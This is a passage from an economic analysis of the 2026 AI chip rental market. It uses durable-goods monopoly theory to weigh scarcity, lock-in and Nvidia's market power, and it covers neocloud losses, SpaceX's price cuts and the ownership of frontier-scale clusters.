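| Building capacity costs money | 4,100 | 3,920 | 4% |

The last row is an example from Bulow's *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* (1986), in which the rent on a machine is 100 minus the number of machines in use, and the capacity to make one machine a year costs 20. A company that rents out its machines builds capacity for 40 a year, while one that sells them builds capacity for only 28. Buyers can see that the seller cannot flood the market, so they pay more at the start.

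McAfee and Wiseman went further and showed that even a tiny cost of capacity overturns Coase's result. The seller keeps at least 29.8% of the ordinary monopoly profit even if it can add capacity at any time, because adding capacity isn't profitable once few buyers remain. In *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, Karp (1995) found that a monopolist can also keep some profit if its product wears out, although his model allows the competitive outcome too.

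All three changes fit AI chips. Demand has grown very quickly, and chips lose value, though how fast is disputed. Nvidia also owns no chip factories. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) expected TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which all the main accelerator designers now need, to run above 100% utilisation in the second half of 2026. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to promise buyers that it won't flood the market.

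In Bulow's example the seller keeps capacity low on purpose, but Nvidia seems to be doing the opposite. Its supply commitments were $50.3 billion in November 2025, according to a copy of its finance chief's commentary on Boardroom Alpha. A year later its purchase commitments were $390 billion, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. The two figures may not cover quite the same items, and higher memory prices explain some of the increase. Even so, a company trying to keep chips scarce would be unlikely to order so many more.

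Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, apply Coase's argument to Nvidia directly. They consider a buyer who values a chip at *y* and expects the price to drop later to *x*. The most that buyer will pay today is

$$p = (1-d)\,y + d\,x$$

where *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how little the buyer loses by waiting. Suppose a chip is worth $60,000 to the buyer now and will cost $35,000 later. A patient buyer, with *d* at 0.9, will pay only $37,500. If *d* is 0.3, because a year without chips would mean a year without revenue, the buyer will pay $52,500.

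In a shortage *d* is low, and Litowitz and colleagues think this is why Nvidia's margins have held. They expect margins to shrink once supply catches up and the market for used chips deepens. That is plausible, but McAfee and Wiseman's result suggests margins could settle well above zero.

### New generations as planned obsolescence

A monopolist can also reduce competition from its old products by making them lose value sooner. In an example from Bulow's 1986 paper, machines cost 20 each to make in the first year, however long they last, and 10 each in the second. A company that rents makes 45 lasting machines and earns 4,050. A company that sells makes 40, half of which fail after a year, then sells 35 new ones in the second year and earns 3,725. If it made only lasting machines, it could earn at most 3,645.

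The gain is only about 2%, so a seller wouldn't sacrifice much to get it. American authorities had forced dominant makers of computers, copiers and shoe machinery to sell some of their output instead of only renting it. Bulow pointed out that such a rule can leave society slightly worse off, because it gives the seller a reason to shorten its products' lives.

Nvidia can lower the rent on its old chips by releasing a much better one, even though the old chips don't fail early. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a yearly release schedule: Vera Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Nvidia says that Rubin can generate text for as little as a tenth of what it costs on Blackwell, the previous generation.

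Litowitz and colleagues see this pace as a burden, since Nvidia keeps reducing the value of chips it has already sold and has to persuade customers to replace clusters that still work. In Bulow's account, the same loss of value helps the seller. Buyers pay less for a chip they expect to lose value, but the seller then gets more for the next one. The second effect is larger in the table above, where the seller earns 48.5 from machines of which half wear out and 45 from lasting ones. This doesn't show that Nvidia chose its schedule for that reason, since a chip maker with strong rivals would also release better chips as fast as it could.

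In 2026, rents for old chips did not move as the theory would suggest. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, a GB300, a Blackwell chip, generates about 17 times as much text as an H100, and Nishball and colleagues estimate that it costs only about 70% more to own. Yet the H100's rent rose to $3.28 in early September.

정 attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips. A new generation doesn't make an old one obsolete if too few customers can get it. H100s also still suit smaller models and fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model with further training), where the newer chips' advantage is probably smaller. In November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of an Nvidia earnings call, Nvidia said that customers were fully using even its older Ampere chips, such as the A100. Sales of the H100's generation, Hopper, had dropped to about $2 billion a quarter, so Nvidia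 was adding little to the stock of old chips when their rents recovered.

The H100 did lose ground to newer chips, though. Its rent was about half the B200's in early September and about a third in late November, if the indexes are comparable. Nvidia shipped its first $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in the quarter to October. Nishball and colleagues calculated in May that, at Nvidia's price at the time, a given amount of computing on a five-year contract would cost about 60% less with Rubin than with a GB300. Owners of GB300s will probably have to charge less once Rubin becomes easy to rent.

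Nvidia also benefits when buyers believe that its chips last, because they will pay more for them, even if Nvidia would later prefer that those chips were no longer in use. In Bulow's basic example, a third of what the first buyers pay is for the machine's value in the second year. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted on X that Nvidia's computing hardware was durable, productive and in high demand for rental.

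### A price below what buyers would pay

Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia could have charged much more in 2026. For the VR NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, they calculate from the owner's costs that an owner on a five-year contract has to charge about $4.92 per GPU-hour to earn 15.6% a year, roughly what GB300 projects were earning.

They then estimate what the chip is worth to a customer. If it were priced the same per unit of computing as the GB300, a Rubin chip would rent for about $12.25 an hour. A more cautious figure, which allows for the usual fall in prices between generations, is $9.63. They estimate that Nvidia could have raised its system price by about 40% and customers would still have got cheaper computing than the past trend implied.

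These ceilings are estimates, not prices anyone paid on a five-year contract, and they were made amid great excitement about AI revenue. Still, short-term B200 rents reached $9.52 in November, so some customers were willing to pay that much for an older chip.

Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia held back on pricing for fear of antitrust action and of driving customers to other chips. TSMC has long shown similar restraint. Nishball and colleagues also think Nvidia underestimated how valuable its chips had become, which would make its restraint partly a mistake. Nvidia charges most customers about the same for GPUs. Its prices for networking equipment vary more, and neoclouds can pay twice as much as hyperscalers for the same switch, but this adds only about 10% to the total capital cost of a rack.

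*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that by November, rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing for its next financial year. The planned increase is just over 15%, well short of 40%.

When a seller charges less than buyers would pay, demand exceeds supply and the seller has to choose who gets the product. If a neocloud could rent Rubin chips at $9.63 on a five-year contract, an allocation of 10,000 would bring it about $410 million a year more than it needs to earn 15.6%. Nvidia decides who gets that money, so some of the rental premium may reflect Nvidia's power even though Nvidia doesn't collect it.

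Nvidia announced in February that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would be among the first clouds to deploy Rubin. By August, it was listing Rubin racks at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and Nebius and may have favoured them for that reason. But both are also large, experienced operators with data centres ready, and even a supplier with no stake in its customers would want its scarce chips to go where they could be switched on. We can't tell from the list which reason mattered.

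### Selling chips and renting them back

Competition is one likely reason Nvidia sells its chips instead of renting them out itself, even if renting earns a monopolist more. In *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986) showed that a monopolist that expects a rival should sell some of its output and rent out the rest, because a customer who already owns a machine is less likely to need the rival's. Bulow reached a similar result and added that selling can cause rivals to produce less.

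Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026. If it had rented them out instead, it would have collected that money over years while paying for buildings and power. It would also have competed directly with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are among its largest customers.

Selling to companies that rent the chips out is an awkward compromise for a chip maker. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* (Purohit, 1995) models a manufacturer that has to go through intermediaries and finds that it prefers intermediaries that sell the product over those that rent it out. This preference depends on the manufacturer being unable to commit to its future prices.

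Nvidia has since signed contracts that expose it to some of the risks of renting out chips. In a rent-back deal, a neocloud orders Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agrees to rent part of the new capacity for several years. The neocloud borrows against that agreement to pay for the chips. Nvidia records the sale at once and pays the rent over time.

Nvidia uses some of the capacity it rents for its own research, and those deals are ordinary rentals. If it doesn't need the capacity, it is in effect refunding part of the price of its chips. These deals take chips away from other customers, but some of the chips would never have reached a data centre without them, so the deals could raise or lower rents.

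The table lists Nvidia's main financial ties to its customers. Some of the rows overlap, so the amounts can't be added together.

| Tie | Amount | Date | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-year agreements to rent cloud capacity | $26.0 billion | November 2025 | Boardroom Alpha |
| Cloud and data-centre leases, of which $32 billion with neoclouds | $102 billion | November 2026 | Tunguz |
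| Shares bought in six months, against $1.2 billion a year earlier | $42.4 billion | February to July 2026 | NVIDIA |
| Investments in leading AI developers | nearly $50 billion | August 2026 | Fortune |
| Most it could owe on guarantees | $108.5 billion | August 2026 | Fortune |

Nvidia's quarterly filing (NVIDIA, 2026) lists the share purchases, along with $3.3 billion invested in companies that finance AI infrastructure. Most of Nvidia's guarantee total in Fortune's August 2026 report backs OpenAI's data centres, and only $3.5 billion backs the leases of AI cloud companies. Tunguz (2026) calculated in August that Nvidia has also given customers longer to pay, from about 45 days to 60.

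Some of these contracts resemble a remedy in Bulow's 1986 paper, in which a seller could put itself in a landlord's position by promising to buy back everything it had sold at a fixed price. In the basic example, a company that sold 5 machines and promised to buy them back at 5 each would gain nothing by selling more in the second year, because if it lowered the price, buyers would return all 5 machines. Buyers would therefore pay the full 10 at the start.

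Nvidia has promised to rent a neocloud's chips if nobody else will, which works in much the same way. It also takes 40% of any revenue above the guaranteed rate, so it gets part of the later rents too. But $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, spread over several years, is less than a fifth of what Nvidia sells in a year to customers other than the hyperscalers. That is probably too little to make buyers confident that Nvidia won't let rents fall.

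A more likely purpose is to keep customers who have no chips of their own. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang defended Nvidia's investments by pointing out that its hardware ran all the top AI models. Colette Kress, the finance chief, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November 2026, has called the investments low-risk. In November she said that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in supporting neoclouds, and that they should bring their own capital and powered buildings. A neocloud that depends on Nvidia for both financing and chips has little freedom to buy from anyone else.

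### Whether the clouds' own chips limit Nvidia

Hyperscalers, counting Meta, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October 2026, 56% of the total. Customers that large can bargain, and they can credibly threaten to buy elsewhere because all of them are developing chips to replace Nvidia's.

Google and Amazon long offered their AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, only for rent through their own clouds, so AI developers couldn't buy them for their own buildings. Google has begun to change this. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps to design and supply the TPU, told investors that Anthropic had placed orders worth $21 billion for complete TPU racks. A month earlier, The Information had reported that Meta was discussing putting TPUs in its own data centres from 2027. At that point Amazon was still offering Trainium only through its cloud. Once Google sells TPUs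 for other companies' data centres, Nvidia faces competition for sales as well as for rentals.

Fear of the hyperscalers' own chips probably holds down Nvidia's prices, since Nishball and colleagues count it among the reasons for Nvidia's restraint on pricing. It has done much less to reduce Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers' purchases rose 71% in the year to October 2026. Purchases by everyone else, including neoclouds, industrial companies and governments, nearly tripled, and in August Kress expected these other buyers to account for about half of the data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026). Tunguz argues that these buyers are Nvidia's best protection against the hyperscalers' chips, and that stricter financing terms weaken that protection.

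A shortage limits rival chips too, because TPUs and Trainium also need TSMC's 3-nanometre lines and scarce memory, and Nvidia has secured a disproportionate share of the supply. Nishball and colleagues conclude that buyers such as Anthropic have to use Nvidia's chips because there aren't enough of the others. They also think Nvidia would gladly pay TSMC more for each wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, if that priced out competitors. Nvidia's huge purchase commitments are evidence that it isn't restricting its own output, but they may well limit how many chips its rivals can make.

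Software also protects Nvidia, because most AI code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving that code to another chip takes engineers whom a small company, unlike a hyperscaler, may not have.

Huang has made a bolder claim, which Litowitz and colleagues repeat, that rival chips would be too expensive even if they were free. A data centre has a fixed supply of power, so if a rival chip does half as much work per watt, the owner loses half the revenue the site could have earned. If an eight-chip Nvidia server costs $500,000, free rival hardware saves the owner $62,500 per chip. Assuming five years of full use and 9.33% interest, the lost revenue exceeds that saving only if Nvidia's chips rent for more than about $3.70 an hour.

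In late 2026, Nvidia's newer chips rented for far more than that on short contracts. But the five-year contracts in company filings work out to about $2.30 to $3.20 an hour, and at those rents the owner would have been better off with the free chips.

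## What profits and new entrants show about the three explanations

All three explanations are consistent with rents far above ownership cost, so high rents alone aren't enough to distinguish them. The explanations differ on who ends up with the money and what happens when another company starts renting out chips.

| Explanation | Who keeps the profit | What a new landlord does to rents |
| --- | --- | --- |
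| Competition under risk and shortage | Anyone who owns chips during a shortage, and nobody for long after it | Lowers them for all customers, soonest where the new chips are on offer |
| Lock-in | The large clouds, in good years and bad | Lowers them for customers who are free to move, and hardly at all for the rest |
| Nvidia's market power | Nvidia, in good years and bad, while clouds earn an ordinary return | Shrinks the clouds' premium but not Nvidia's margin, which only rival chips threaten |

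More than one of these can be true at once, since a cloud can overcharge its captive customers and still overpay Nvidia.

### Where the money from one GPU-hour goes

The next table splits the rent on a B200 under two contracts. Both cases assume a $500,000 eight-chip server, 18% more for networking and storage, a five-year life, and a 5.9% loan for three-quarters of the cost. The five-year contract pays $3.20 an hour, roughly Nscale's average, with no idle hours. The short-term contract pays the late-November rent of $9.52 an hour, with the chip idle 30% of the time.

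| Who receives it | Five-year contract at $3.20 | Short-term rental at $9.52 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and other hardware suppliers | $1.68 | $2.41 |
| Lenders, as interest | $0.23 | $0.33 |
| Data-centre owner | $0.43 | $0.62 |
| Power company, staff and repairs | $0.61 | $0.74 |
| The cloud | $0.24 | $5.43 |

Nvidia keeps much of the money spent on hardware as profit. Its operating profit, what remains after the costs of making and developing its products, was 67% of revenue in the quarter to October 2026. If Nvidia receives 85% of what the owner spends on hardware, it makes about 96 cents of profit per hour on the five-year contract, four times as much as the cloud. At the short-term rent, the cloud makes about four times as much as Nvidia, $5.43 per hour against $1.37. Both comparisons depend on the 85% share, which is a guess because server makers and other suppliers take a cut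 that nobody publishes.

Nvidia earns its profit once, when it sells the server, so that profit doesn't depend on later rent. Its profit per rented hour is higher in the second column only because idle time leaves fewer rented hours to spread the profit over.

The lenders' share depends on who the cloud's customers are. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports early talks on a CoreWeave loan at 7 to 7.5%, backed by customer contracts. The company's junk bonds, which have no such backing, yield about twice as much. A cloud that borrowed the whole cost of the B200's hardware at 14.5% instead of 7.25% would need about 41 cents more per hour, which is more than its profit on the five-year contract.

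None of the three explanations covers the customer, who may also keep a large part of the gain. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% within months. They concluded that AI developers, not clouds or chip makers, were collecting most of the new value.

Developers' position has probably worsened since. According to Ornn figures reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), B200 rents rose 48% from late August to late November, while the average price of a million Anthropic tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75. A developer renting at those prices would have to get 2.9 times as many tokens out of each GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. Better software can sometimes do that, and developers on long contracts don't pay the new rents.

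### Nvidia's profits and the neoclouds' losses

The latest quarterly results are for the quarter that ended on 25 October for Nvidia (NVIDIA) and on 30 September for CoreWeave (Dina) and Nebius (金融界, *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧*, 2026).

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Share of revenue | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% | $65.3 billion profit |
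| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | $207 million | 6% | $709 million loss |
| Nebius | $981 million | $50 million | 5% | $38 million loss |

Nvidia's net income for that one quarter was about five times the revenue CoreWeave expects for the whole of 2026.

Nvidia's steady gross margin is better evidence of market power than the size of its profit. The margin was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025, when a typical one-year H100 contract paid less than the cost of owning the chip. A year later, when short-term B200 rents were double the cost of ownership, it was 74.8%. The market-power explanation predicts that Nvidia would keep its margin when rents were low. But when rents rose, Nvidia left most of the increase to others.

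Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71 and 72% next quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing. Revenue should reach about $130 billion, but with the lower margin and an extra week in the quarter, gross profit per week would stay flat at about $6.6 billion. Nvidia seems to be absorbing higher component costs until its price rise takes effect in 2027. A seller in a shortage could have passed those costs on immediately, unless it had already agreed prices for the orders.

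The neoclouds are losing money despite high rents. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that rents for its newest chips were "setting new highs" (Fortune, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*, 2026). Older chips were renting at prices last seen years before. Yet the company had just lost $626 million in three months.

Old contracts explain some of this. By the end of September, CoreWeave's customers had signed up for $132.5 billion of future services, about nine times its yearly revenue at the current rate. It now earns most of its revenue at rents agreed earlier, so November's prices barely show up in its accounts. Those prices may never affect its revenue from chips already on long contracts.

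Growth accounts for more. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, against revenue of about $13 billion. A company building that fast pays for sites and staff well before the chips there earn anything. CoreWeave's operating result did improve as the shortage deepened, from a loss of 2% of revenue in the second quarter to a profit of 6% in the third.

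Interest takes far more than that, costing CoreWeave $846 million in the third quarter, or 23% of revenue. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* shows interest at 25% of revenue in the second quarter and 22% a year earlier. The share has been about the same in a slack market and a very tight one, because the company's borrowing to expand has kept pace with its revenue. At the latest quarter's rate, annual operating profit is less than 2% of its $46.9 billion of debt. Some of that debt paid for chips that aren't in use yet, but so far the company has not collected much of a premium.

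Nebius's results are harder to interpret because it writes off its chips over four years, while CoreWeave uses six. Its adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was $466 million, which is $415 million more than its operating profit. If all $415 million were depreciation of chips, a six-year schedule would cut it by a third and raise the operating margin from 5% to about 19%. The 19% is an upper limit because the $415 million also includes other items. The results also predate the list prices that took effect on 1 October.

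Nebius is also spending far more than it takes in. 第一财经's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) puts its planned spending at about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. Its third-quarter revenue was $981 million, a rate of just under $4 billion a year.

These losses are evidence against neoclouds having market power of their own, but not against scarcity rent. That rent goes to whoever has chips available to rent at the new price, and in 2026 most neocloud chips weren't available. But CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, more than twice its quarterly revenue. These customers are in effect lending CoreWeave the money to build their clusters, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily rent the chips elsewhere.

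### What the hyperscalers' accounts hide

If customers are locked in, the large clouds should make steady profits, and their annual accounts show that they do. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of 37% of sales in 2024, Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division made 42% in the year to June 2025, and Google's cloud made 14% in 2024. Lock-in would explain why Amazon and Microsoft, which have the most established customers, had much higher margins than Google. But their size could also explain the gap, because the largest clouds can spread their fixed costs over more customers.

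These margins cover databases, storage and ordinary servers as well as AI, and Microsoft's division also sells software such as Windows Server. If AI were a fifth of Amazon's cloud sales, an overall margin of 37% could mean that AI broke even while other services earned 46%, or that AI earned 37% like everything else. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which is true. The accounts also predate the shortage of 2026, so they can't show how much the hyperscalers gained from it.

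In the spring of 2025, when H100s were easy to rent, Amazon charged $3.93 an hour for a prepaid H100, over 40% more than the roughly $2.75 midpoint of on-demand prices in SemiAnalysis's surveys. Scarcity can't explain that gap. Either Amazon's customers were getting something extra, such as guaranteed dates and support, or they found it too much trouble to leave.

### SpaceX becomes a landlord

SpaceX rents out much of the capacity it built for its own models. In a competitive market, an entrant like this should bring rents down, but for months it didn't. Anthropic took over the use of Colossus 1 in May 2026, yet Ornn's B200 rent rose from $4.95 in late April to $8.77 in October.

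A new chip owner doesn't necessarily add much supply to the open rental market. Anthropic and Google took most of SpaceX's capacity, so a startup looking for 500 chips gained nothing directly. It may have gained indirectly, if Anthropic and Google would otherwise have outbid it elsewhere. SpaceX did offer some small clusters of Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200, B300 and GB300), asking $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour.

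In the last week of November, SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that SpaceX had cut that price to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers pay. It also said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering those chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Ornn's H200 index stood at $6.53.

These details are second-hand, and 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) points out that SemiAnalysis had not published the note, that neither company had confirmed it, and that Anthropic's reason was unclear. Musk disputed part of the account, saying that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). He did not dispute that small deployments had become cheaper.

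Ornn's indexes had already turned by then. SpaceX资讯 gives the falls:

| Chip | Peak | Rent in late November | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | mid-October, about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| H200 | 11 November, about $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | 8 November, about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |

SpaceX's old price for Blackwell chips was above the B300's October peak, and its new price range includes the late-November rent. SpaceX therefore seems to be catching up with a market that had been falling for five or six weeks, rather than starting a price war. Parekh calls the price cut the "first canary" and repeats SemiAnalysis's explanation that SpaceX has a strong reason to find tenants quickly, because most of its leases are short and a wave of Nvidia's next chips arrives in 2027.

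Rents were still well above cost after the cuts. The lowest new Blackwell price is more than double the $4.47 ownership cost of a B200 rented 70% of the time, and the $5 H200 price is about two-thirds above its $2.99 ownership cost. SemiAnalysis assumes a GB300 rent of about $12 in its model and still expects good returns on new Blackwell projects.

The H200 offer's 23% discount is hard to interpret because the offer is an asking price for a very large block of chips that tenants can use only from 2027, while Ornn's index records short rentals available now. Either a bulk discount or an expected fall in rents would produce such a gap. If SpaceX rented out the whole cluster at $5 for a year, it would collect about $2.2 billion, or about $670 million less than at Ornn's rent.

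### Where the new supply came from

SemiAnalysis's own contract figures show the rents on B300s and GB300s falling 10% in November, the first monthly drop since its records for most of these contracts began. 赵 relays its explanation, which is that three sources were refilling a short-term market that long contracts had all but emptied:

- An Nvidia programme called AICP is helping neoclouds such as Firmus, SharonAI and GMI to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
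- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and intends to put capacity on the short-term market without signing tenants first.
- American export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to foreign customers, in need of new tenants.

The Nvidia programme and the export rules together add about 900 megawatts, enough for about 430,000 chips at SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts. JPMorgan, which Parekh cites, put shipments of all new AI chips in 2026 at 16.3 million, so the addition is under 3% of a year's supply. It could still move short-term rents a lot, because long contracts leave so few other chips for that market. This magnified the autumn rise in spot prices and also magnifies the fall.

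SemiAnalysis says demand hasn't weakened, but figures from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, give some reason to doubt that. Its customers' spending on AI tokens jumped 42% in July, then grew only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Growth picked up in November, and by the middle of the month weekly spending was 12% higher than four weeks earlier. Token prices were falling, so use may still have grown quickly when spending didn't. But chip rents rose fastest in the months when spending by Ramp's customers grew least, so competition among AI developers for chips probably pushed up rents more than their customers' spending did. A market that depends on a few developers can turn quickly when one of them changes its plans.

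Nvidia's role in the new supply fits the theory of its power fairly well. A cloud's premium raises the rent, which discourages customers from using more chips, and Nvidia gets none of the premium. If a 10% rise in rent cuts use by about 5%, halving rents would raise use by about 40%, and Nvidia would sell the extra chips. Nvidia therefore gains when clouds compete harder, at least once it can make enough chips to meet demand. It also decides which new clouds get chips, so it partly controls entry into the market.

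### Why small customers paid more

Before the cut, SpaceX's small customers paid $3 to $5.50 an hour more than its largest ones. Cloud providers could charge such a premium because small customers cost more to serve, because they bargain badly, or because chips were scarce.

Cost to serve can't explain much of the premium. At $4 an hour per chip, a customer with 500 chips would pay about $17.5 million extra a year, enough for almost 90 engineers at $200,000 each. Idle time is a better candidate, but it doesn't fit the timing. A chip rented for 70% of the year at $15.70 an hour, close to SpaceX's old price, brings in as much as one rented all year at $11. In a shortage, though, a provider can replace a departing customer within days. The risk of idle chips grows when the market cools, so the premium should have risen in November, but it vanished.

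Bargaining power is a better explanation. A developer that wants 100,000 chips can threaten to build its own data centre or sign a five-year contract with a hyperscaler. A startup can only threaten to go to another cloud provider, which doesn't work when they are all full. So SpaceX's bargaining power over small customers came mostly from the shortage, and it should fade as other clouds have chips to offer.

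Some of the premium may reflect when the prices were set. SpaceX agreed terms with Anthropic in the spring, before B200 rents doubled, while small customers were paying the autumn price. The large customers' rate is also uncertain. Tunguz's figure of $5.27 per chip-hour, from SpaceX's filings, is about half of SemiAnalysis's $10 to $12, probably because it averages in older chips such as the H100 and H200.

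Lock-in explains none of this. Small customers on short leases paid the highest rents, even though almost nothing ties them to SpaceX and most of them had never rented from it before 2026.

### Whether large clusters went the other way

Musk responded to the reports in a post on 28 November, which EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) describes. He wrote that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them significantly, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising.

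This is plausible, because a developer that needs 50,000 connected chips can't use ten separate clusters of 5,000 instead. Very few of the many cloud providers that can assemble a small cluster can build a large one. New neoclouds would then lower rents for the customers they can serve, but not for the others.

But Musk has an interest in this claim because he rents out large clusters, and two of SemiAnalysis's findings count against it. The 50,000 H200s on offer at 23% below the market form one cluster, ten times his dividing line. 赵 reports that buyers could already reserve blocks of 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and bargain over the price. Neither finding is conclusive, because the H200s are an old generation that few developers would choose for a frontier training run, and a reservation for February may cost less than chips that are running today.

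The rising average is also weak evidence, because it depends on the mix of chips. Suppose a company rents out 100,000 older chips at $5 and 50,000 newer ones at $11, an average of $7. If it delivers another 50,000 newer chips at $11, the average rises to $8 although neither price has changed. SpaceX was delivering new capacity to its largest customers that autumn.

Musk's behaviour as a customer is more persuasive. In early December he offered on X to rent GB300s for running Grok, SpaceX's own model, so that every chip in Colossus 2 not rented to others could be used for training. He wanted only chips that were already switched on. Grok can run on scattered servers, so renting them would let SpaceX use capacity that anyone can supply and free capacity that hardly anyone can. SpaceX had just cut its prices for small clusters, so the request is odd unless those clusters were already taken or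 not yet running. The offer was also not a commitment, and signed leases at high rents would be better evidence.

### Which explanation fits which customers

For startups and others renting from neoclouds for months at a time, scarcity explains most of what happened. Rents doubled within half a year and then fell by up to a quarter in about six weeks, while switching costs and Nvidia's prices barely moved. But rents are still far above ownership cost, so the evidence only half confirms this explanation. If rents on Blackwell chips stopped falling at $8 or $9 while providers had idle chips, competition would no longer be a good explanation.

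Nvidia makes the largest profit when developers sign five-year cloud contracts. The cloud companies compete hard for these contracts and mostly earn ordinary returns. Nvidia's gross margin stayed at about 73 to 75 percent through both a slump and a boom. That high margin may be a reward for better chips and software, but it is still evidence of market power.

Lock-in best fits established businesses that rent modest numbers of GPUs from the cloud that already holds their data. They paid more than other customers even when chips were plentiful. The evidence is thinner here, because we can't confirm lock-in from the hyperscalers' accounts and the extra payment partly buys services. If rents at SpaceX and the new neoclouds keep falling in 2027 while Amazon's prepaid price stays the same, the most likely reason will be customers' reluctance to move.

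Five-year contracts for Rubin should show how the clouds and Nvidia divide the next round of profit. Nishball and colleagues calculate that, at Nvidia's May 2026 prices, a neocloud that charged $8.00 an hour instead of the $4.92 it needs would earn 38% a year. Rents near $4.92 would mean that competition among clouds had passed the benefit of Nvidia's restraint on prices to developers. Rents near $8.00 would leave the profit with the clouds and give Nvidia a strong reason to raise its prices by more than 15%.

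## Who controls the clusters big enough for frontier training

The five-year contracts that bring Nvidia its largest profits also determine which companies can train the most capable models. The hourly price of using a chip doesn't show who owns the chip or who can end its use, and for the largest clusters those are often different companies.

Anthropic uses SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and from early 2027 either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Google owns most of the chips that its AI lab, Google DeepMind, trains on, so no outside owner can take those chips away, though Google's management could give them to another division. Microsoft rents some GPUs from neoclouds and rents them to its own customers, who can lose access if either Microsoft or the neocloud fails to deliver.

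### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI uses chip makers' sales, company accounts and analysts' figures to estimate who owns AI chips. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds, and estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of total AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100 equivalents, nearly 4 million of them in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

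"Owner" is a loose term in these figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a lab rents as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners. Outside investors also own part of some data centres that Epoch assigns to a single technology company, and lenders may have a claim on the chips.

For frontier training, the size of single sites matters more than the total. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. These were the largest in operation in early November 2026:

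| Data centre | IT power | Who supplies the computing | Main user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 megawatts | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 megawatts | SpaceX | SpaceX, which rents part to Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 megawatts | Oracle | OpenAI |

Epoch infers many of these figures from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is much smaller than that margin of error. One site can also run many separate jobs, so a gigawatt of power doesn't imply a gigawatt training run.

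The ranking changes quickly. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

### Counting by owner and by user

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the squares:

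$$\text{Index} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market with one company scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and regulators presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market harms competition.

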